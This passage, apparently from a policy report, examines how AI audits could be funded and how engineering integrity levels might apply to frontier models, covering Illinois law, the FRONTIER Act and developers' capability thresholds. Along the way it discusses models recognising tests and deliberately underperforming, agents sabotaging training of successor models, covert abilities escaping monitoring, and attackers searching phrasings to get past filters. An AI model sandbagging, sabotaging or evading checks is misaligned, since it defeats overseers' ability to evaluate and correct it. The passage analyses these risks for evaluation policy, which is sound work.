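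4. The fund pays for completed stages of work, whatever the evaluators find.

Evaluators would not be paid more for finding more failures, because a bonus would give them a reason to exaggerate. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

A separate oversight body would decide which organizations qualified and inspect samples of their work, but would not evaluate AI itself. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access. If evaluators asked for a model's complete training records and the company offered a sample, the arbitrator would decide whether the sample was enough, and the decision would be final and legally binding. If important evidence was still missing, the evaluators could report that they had too little information to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding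 evidence.

Kalkar and colleagues base the fund partly on two American precedents. Public companies pay a compulsory fee to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees toward the government's review of their clinical trials. In both cases, the industry has to pay for its own oversight but does not control it. Neither is a close match, because public companies still choose the firms that audit them, and the reviewers of drug trials work for the government. The Gujarat reforms are a much closer match, except for their repeat measurements, which would be hard to copy for AI.

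They also warn against a voluntary version. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trust keeps the money separate from Meta, but the board still depends on Meta to refill it.

A compulsory fund would solve only part of the problem. A committee that assigns evaluators can't avoid friendships between evaluators and developers if nearly everyone qualified belongs to the same small circle. The fund would also need protection from politicians, who have cut or tried to cut the budgets of independent checkers at NASA and the Pentagon. Most of the institutions in the proposal don't exist yet, and building them would take years.

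Illinois could start sooner with a simpler system. The state will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its law. Lawmakers could raise that fee to cover the audits too, and let a state agency assign the auditors. The agency would need enough expertise to choose them well.

### Should audits cover only catastrophes?

Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that audit laws for frontier developers cover only catastrophic risk. An AI system that wrongly rejected 100,000 job applicants or caused 30 deaths would not meet the Illinois definition. Frontier developers have most of the information about how their models work, but the employers, schools and hospitals that use the models have to decide whether they are suitable. If lawmakers build the whole evaluation profession around frontier developers' questions, those organizations may find few evaluators who can help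 them.

Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, relied on an outside company for data about its automated system and failed to give state auditors complete and reliable data on time. An audit of a frontier developer's safety framework would not help with a problem like that.

Instead, they want lawmakers to decide which uses of AI need independent evaluation based on how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are, how much the system does on its own, and whether people can challenge its decisions. This is closer to how engineers assign integrity levels than any revenue threshold is. Some of the coauthors run a project that tests AI in everyday use, so they have an interest in wider demand for that work, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

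The main argument for starting with catastrophes is that qualified evaluators are scarce. If they can examine only a handful of systems properly, it makes sense to begin with those that could kill thousands of people, because nobody can undo that harm. People treated unfairly by a hiring system can at least complain, sue or get the decision reversed, although many never find out what happened. Existing laws also cover some everyday harms, and the FRONTIER Act would leave in place general laws and state rules on how people use AI.

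Obernolte gives a different reason in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, saying that regulation has to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" and that his bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. A narrow law does spare small companies the cost of an audit, which is a reason to limit who is audited. But small companies would be spared just the same if the audits covered everyday harms at the same few large developers.

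Few people can test a model for help with biological weapons, so it makes sense to put them on that work first. Their scarcity is a weaker reason to leave everything else out, because evaluating a hiring system takes different skills, such as knowledge of employment and statistics. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving organizations for particular kinds of work, so evaluators in the two fields need not compete for the same people. They would still compete for money and regulators' attention, but lawmakers could limit that competition by reserving part of the fund for catastrophic risks.

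## What the cases share and whether a frontier model can be given an integrity level

The arrangements for checking dangerous systems differ in what sets the level of checking, what the level changes, and who pays, learns the results and can act on them:

| Case | What sets the level | What the level changes | Who pays the checkers | Who sees the findings | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
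| IEEE 1012 | Consequence, plus likelihood or possible mitigation | Minimum checks; independence only as guidance | In the most independent form, someone other than the developer | Developers and program managers, at the same time | The customer, by refusing delivery |
| NASA flight software | Crew, cost, radioactive material and priority; then the effect of a failure and the chance of hidden defects | Whether outsiders check, then how deeply | Usually a central NASA account | Project managers, engineers and safety staff | NASA's managers |
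| Military software | Severity, and how far the software acts alone | Depth of checks, and who must sign if the program skips them | The weapon program | The program, and officials who must accept the risk | The official who must accept the risk |
| Nuclear weapons software | Whether the software can affect a critical signal | Depth of checks, and whether outsiders do them | Someone other than the developer | The Air Force Safety Center | The Air Force |
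| Pentagon testing office | Whether the weapon is a major program | Whether an outside director must report before full production | The Pentagon | The secretary of defense and Congress | The officials who approve production |
| Airliner software | Worst effect of a failure | Number of objectives, and how many need a second person | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and the FAA for work it has not delegated | The FAA |
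| AI Assurance Levels | Whoever commissions the audit | Depth and independence together | Possibly the company at the two lower levels; someone else above them | The company and, in summary, the public; an oversight body from AAL-3 | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | No level; the company decides what to offer | Nothing | METR's donors, with free computing from Anthropic | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | Anthropic |
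| Illinois audit law | Computing power and revenue | Whether the developer needs an audit | The developer | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Computing power, revenue and AI spending | Whether the developer also needs ongoing assessment | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time | The secretary of commerce |

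In the engineering schemes, depth increases gradually, but independence often comes all at once. A NASA project either qualifies for independent verification and validation or it doesn't. The Air Force brings in an outside organization for the second of its three kinds of nuclear check and keeps the same separation for the third. In airliner software, the number of objectives that need a second person rises from 5 to 33, but that person can still be a close colleague. The difference between depth and independence may be practical, since a project can run slightly more tests but can't easily make its checkers slightly more independent of their boss.

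Hardly any checkers can stop a release themselves. They rely on someone else who wants the results and can act on them, such as a customer, the FAA or Congress. The voluntary arrangements in AI have nobody in that role, and this distinguishes them from the engineering cases more than any detail of the grading does.

People who benefit from a low grade also often help set it, as Boeing did with MCAS. Rules based on cost or revenue mostly avoid this problem.

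The schemes differ most in how they treat likelihood. IEEE's matrix uses it, NASA looks for hidden defects instead, and the military standard and the airliner levels grade software without it.

### IEEE-USA's proposal

IEEE-USA, which represents about 150,000 American members of the institute behind IEEE 1012, has argued for several years that governments should use the standard's levels for AI. In April 2022, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting voluntary guidance on AI risk. IEEE-USA's *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) asked NIST for tiers, with the strictest risk management for systems that affect people's lives, well-being or liberty. It recommended IEEE 1012 as a way to identify situations that call for more intensive checks, including independent ones.

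IEEE-USA published the full proposal in August 2023 in *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard*. Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Outlines Risk-Based Approach for AI Regulation* summarizes it, although IEEE 1012 was not new. Under the proposal, lawmakers would adapt the standard's risk matrix and decide what each level required. High-risk systems would be subject to requirements for as long as they were in use, while low-risk systems would face few barriers. Lawmakers could make independent review compulsory at the highest risk level.

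In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, urged the government to require independent audits of high-risk AI, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024). Its administrator added that what counts as high risk would differ by sector.

The proposal suits an AI system with one job. If a program tells ambulance dispatchers which patient to reach first, engineers can say what happens when it gets the order wrong, who might catch the mistake and how long they would have. A lawmaker could then require independent checks of that program but not of one that schedules ambulance cleaning.

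A frontier model has no single use. In a 2022 letter, IEEE-USA warned that general-purpose systems deal with unpredictable inputs and need "bespoke evaluation".

### Grading one model on four hazards

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can answer customers' questions, write software, discuss biology and work for hours as an agent. The developer already uses it internally. A team grades four hazards with the IEEE matrix, then grades them again with the standard's other scheme, which replaces likelihood with the possibility of mitigation. Its ratings might look like this:

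| Hazard | Consequence | Likelihood | Matrix level | Possible mitigation | Mitigation-based level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a customer about a refund | Negligible | Reasonable | 2 | Complete | 2 |
| Help with a cyberattack on a hospital | Catastrophic | Occasional | 3 or 4 | Partial | 3 or 4 |
| Help with a biological weapon | Catastrophic | Infrequent | 3 | Little, once the pathogen spreads | 4 |
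| Sabotage by an agent inside the developer | Catastrophic | Infrequent | 3 | Partial | 3 or 4 |

Most of these ratings are open to argument. The refund error is negligible because the company can apologize and pay. If a parent asks the same model how much medicine to give a child, a wrong answer could be fatal, and the matrix would put it at level 3 or higher. A wrong answer can therefore be a hazard at any level.

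The sabotage entry covers an equally wide range of severity. An agent could delete a colleague's experiment and set the work back a week, or, far more seriously, tamper with the training of the model that will replace it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, addresses sabotage that leaves the world with "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

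The strangest result in the table is that the matrix assigns level 3 to a pathogen that could kill millions of people and level 3 or 4 to an attack on one hospital. The mitigation-based scheme does better, but it assigns the possible pandemic the same level as any death that nobody could prevent.

Three of the four hazards reach level 3 or 4, so the model as a whole does too. That level means a frontier model needs rigorous checking, which the team probably already knew.

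### One death and a million deaths

IEEE's matrix assigns level 3 or higher to any possible catastrophe, however unlikely. Almost any frontier model could somehow contribute to someone's death, so nearly all would be rated level 3 or 4. The levels would therefore not help a regulator decide which models most need the few qualified evaluators.

The obvious fix is to add levels at the top. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) moves in this direction by adapting a general NIST scale of harm for AI. It widens the category for harm to the nation to include "society as a whole" and adds factors that could make the harm severe or catastrophic for society.

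Lawmakers and companies have also drawn usable lines inside IEEE's catastrophic row. Illinois counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Anthropic's policy singles out new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A regulator could combine the two:

- **Level 4:** one or more deaths, up to the Illinois threshold
- **Level 5:** harm above that threshold but short of a pandemic like COVID-19
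- **Level 6:** harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse

The hospital attack would then get level 4 or 5 and the pathogen level 6, which is a more sensible order.

But new levels are useful only if they bring new checks. Level 4 in IEEE 1012 already calls for the most thorough version of each task. A regulator could require an AAL-3 audit at level 6, but auditors can't yet carry one out. The higher level would still make the shortfall visible, because a developer that released a level 6 model on weaker evidence would have to disclose that.

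### One network and thousands of uses

On the imaginary spacecraft, the camera software could keep its low level as long as it ran on its own computer. Engineers can't separate a neural network this way. Its knowledge of viruses and its knowledge of invoices are spread through the same weights, and nobody knows how to move the knowledge of viruses to a separate computer. The whole network therefore gets the highest level, even if most customers only want help with invoices.

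The software around the model does have parts that can be graded separately. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions could get the highest level, while a menu for changing the color of the chat window could get the lowest. Account checks, monitoring systems and the servers that store the weights could also be given levels. Grading these parts gives ordinary software checkers plenty to do, but it leaves the network itself ungraded.

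Another answer is to grade each deployment, which fits both IEEE 1012's rule on reused software and Kalkar and colleagues' emphasis on the setting. Using a model to sort a bookkeeper's invoices, with a person checking the totals, might be a level 1 deployment, while using the same model to suggest doses in a hospital would be level 3 or 4. The developer's own use also counts as a deployment, and an agent that can edit training code might get the highest level.

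This works well for harms that come from a particular use, but Barrett and colleagues point out that it misses failures that can hit many products at once because they share a general-purpose model. Suppose 10,000 companies use one model to approve payments, and each correctly rates a day of errors as marginal. If the developer then ships a faulty update, all 10,000 have errors on the same day, and no one has rated the combined harm.

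Stolen weights cause a similar problem, because they come without the customer's safeguards. So the developer needs one grade for dangers that follow the model everywhere, and customers need separate grades for what they do with it. IEEE-USA seems to want some of each. Three months after it proposed adapting the matrix, its *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked for proper vetting of any AI system likely to cause harm, "regardless of its use context".

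### Grading the argument for safety

The argument that a model is safe has separable parts, though the model itself may not. Anthropic's August risk report already breaks its case about misalignment into claims. For example, the claim that Anthropic has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment rests on four smaller claims about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the particular training these models received, and tests of the finished models.

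An evaluator could grade each claim by supposing that it was false and working out what would still prevent a disaster. One such claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If it was false, monitoring and other safeguards might still catch a misbehaving agent. But METR found this claim more convincing than the monitoring, so the argument for safety depends mostly on the claim, and it should get the highest grade. A claim with several strong backups could get a lower grade.

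This approach gives evaluators a definite statement to verify, which AI usually lacks. It also directs the best evaluators to the few claims that matter most and allows less depth for the rest.

It has two serious weaknesses. The developer writes the list of claims, and a danger that is not on the list gets no grade. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. All the other claims depend on it, and the people who wrote the analysis are badly placed to notice what they left out, so this claim may need outside review the most.

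The claims can also fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, the evidence about what the models can do and the evidence about what they tend to do could both be wrong, so neither claim could be relied on as a backup for the other.

### Likelihood when someone is trying to cause the failure

For some AI failures, a developer can measure how often the state that triggers an error will arise. For example, it can ask a model 10,000 questions about refunds and count the wrong answers to get a decent estimate of how often customers will receive one.

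The method breaks down for misuse, because attackers look for the triggering state on purpose. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets a dangerous request past a filter. An ordinary user would almost never stumble on it, so a team might rate the state as infrequent. But an attacker can write a program that tries 10,000 different phrasings. If each has an independent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

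1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 0.63

Once an attacker finds a phrasing that works, anyone can use it until the developer notices, so the likelihood rises from "infrequent" to "reasonable" even though the model hasn't changed.

The rating is also circular. Whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and "how they test them", as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. So a team that needs the likelihood of misuse to decide how thoroughly to test the safeguards won't know it until the testing is over.

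People guess at risks when they lack data, and Murphy and Matthews (2026) say in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that current risk assessment in industry relies heavily on subjective judgment. These guesses also become outdated quickly. For example, a California State Assembly committee analysis described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic. Since then, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into other organizations' computers.

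The military standard avoids this problem by classifying software according to how far it acts without a person or another safeguard, which suits agents well. An agent that proposes changes to training code would fall into the third control category if an engineer must approve the changes and they must pass independent tests. For a catastrophic hazard, that gives a criticality index of 2, the second most critical. An agent that makes the changes itself overnight would get an index of 1, even if someone reads the logs in the morning, because the damage may already be done. Anthropic's August report similarly distinguishes monitoring after the event from controls that block an action, such as confining an agent to a sealed part of a computer.

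Degree of control is much less useful for assessing misuse. The standard gives credit when a person has to complete the software's command, on the assumption that this person wants to prevent an accident. In misuse, the person who has to act is the hazard, because someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen wants to complete the job.

For misuse, mitigation is the better substitute. The team can count the independent barriers an attacker would still have to get past, such as the model's refusals, a separate filter, and screening by companies that sell DNA. It can check whether each barrier exists and try to defeat it, without estimating how many people will attack. In their guidance, Barrett and colleagues similarly aim for processes that an outsider can check even when nobody can yet measure the probability or consequences of a risk.

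Mitigation also involves guesswork. Filters that one company trains on the same data may miss the same requests, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### Models that recognize a test

Integrity levels are based on the assumption that a system behaves in testing as it will in use. Unlike a brake, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better or hide an ability. In a November 2023 statement, IEEE-USA raised a version of this concern by asking the government for ways to identify features of AI systems that could cause current tests to "misinform decision makers or the public".

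If this happens, it mainly weakens the evidence. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of pathogen knowledge is as dangerous as one that shows its full ability, so the consequence is the same, but a passing result deserves less confidence. The integrity level is affected only if a developer uses the same test to assign it. A model that deliberately scored low on a biology test could then receive a lower level and a less rigorous evaluation.

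A regulator could prevent this by raising the model's level immediately if a test reveals a dangerous ability, but lowering it only if the test finds none and evaluators also have good evidence that the test measured the model's full ability. That evidence could come from the model's internal workings, earlier versions or training records, all of which require deeper access than a customer gets.

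The rule would be expensive, because evaluators may never be sure that a model performed as well as it could, so some harmless models would stay at a high level. It also can't help with an ability that nobody thought to test for. But the Air Force does something similar with nuclear software, where the checkers assume that someone may have designed the code to pass.

Under Anthropic's policy, analysts assessing risk at its most advanced threshold should consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect, because AI systems might by then do much of the research behind the assessment and be good at deception.

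### Are developers' capability thresholds integrity levels?

Frontier developers already grade their models by dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, came close to a set of integrity levels. The policy defined capability levels, required safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

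In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with separate plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations alone. The version in force since July has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Safeguards recommended for the industry | Strength of the safety argument | Does crossing it require outside review? |
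|---|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Restrictions that are hard to get around, and precautions against opportunistic theft | Strong | No |
| The model can replace the few specialists able to develop new ones | Similar measures, but strong enough to stop well-resourced groups | Strong, to a higher standard | No |
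| A model with wide access and some capacity for deception could plausibly commit disastrous sabotage | Restricted access, code review and monitoring | Simple at first, then stronger as the risk becomes harder to rule out | No |
| AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress | Protection against the strongest attackers, and against insiders up to the chief executive | Very high, allowing for manipulated evidence | Yes, at least if the public risk report is heavily redacted |

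The thresholds scale safeguards and, to some extent, the depth of the evidence. The sabotage threshold resembles a control category because it depends on how much people rely on a model and what the model can access, as well as on what it can do.

At a minimum, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only at the last threshold. Anthropic could conclude that a model was able to help create a new pathogen as harmful as COVID-19 and still not be required to get an outside review. The company says it is working toward regular outside reviews, and METR has reviewed its reports when no threshold required a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, can also ask for a review at any time.

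Once the duty applies, the rules on independence are fairly strict. The trust must approve the reviewers. Neither they nor anyone above them in their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there, though friendships are allowed. Reviewers see a nearly complete risk report and may publish criticism, as long as they protect confidential information. They can't block anything, because the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

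OpenAI and Google DeepMind use thresholds in much the same way. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two, High and Critical. A model at High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needed them during development. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" that triggered stronger security and a review of the case for safety. Both companies could bring in outside evaluators when they judged it useful, but neither required more independent evaluation at a higher level.

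The developer also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, which can be hard to tell. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It sensibly responded by promising a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

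The current version of that threshold has a numerical test, which a company can meet if AI probably accounts for much of a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of computing power and efficiency that together improve ninefold in a normal year. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

So the company would be looking for roughly an 81-fold improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the judgment was close this summer. Anthropic said in its public report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

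On November 9, Anthropic published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. The next day, it disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a model and the second is about the company's overall progress.

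Acting on a forecast helps because a speedup appears in test results only after the research that caused it is over. Anthropic has admitted that it did not recognize one such acceleration until afterward. But outsiders can't check the forecast, since Anthropic had METR leave forecasts for future models out of its published assessment. It is also unclear how the rule on outside review applies to the determination, because the rule covers reports on models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.
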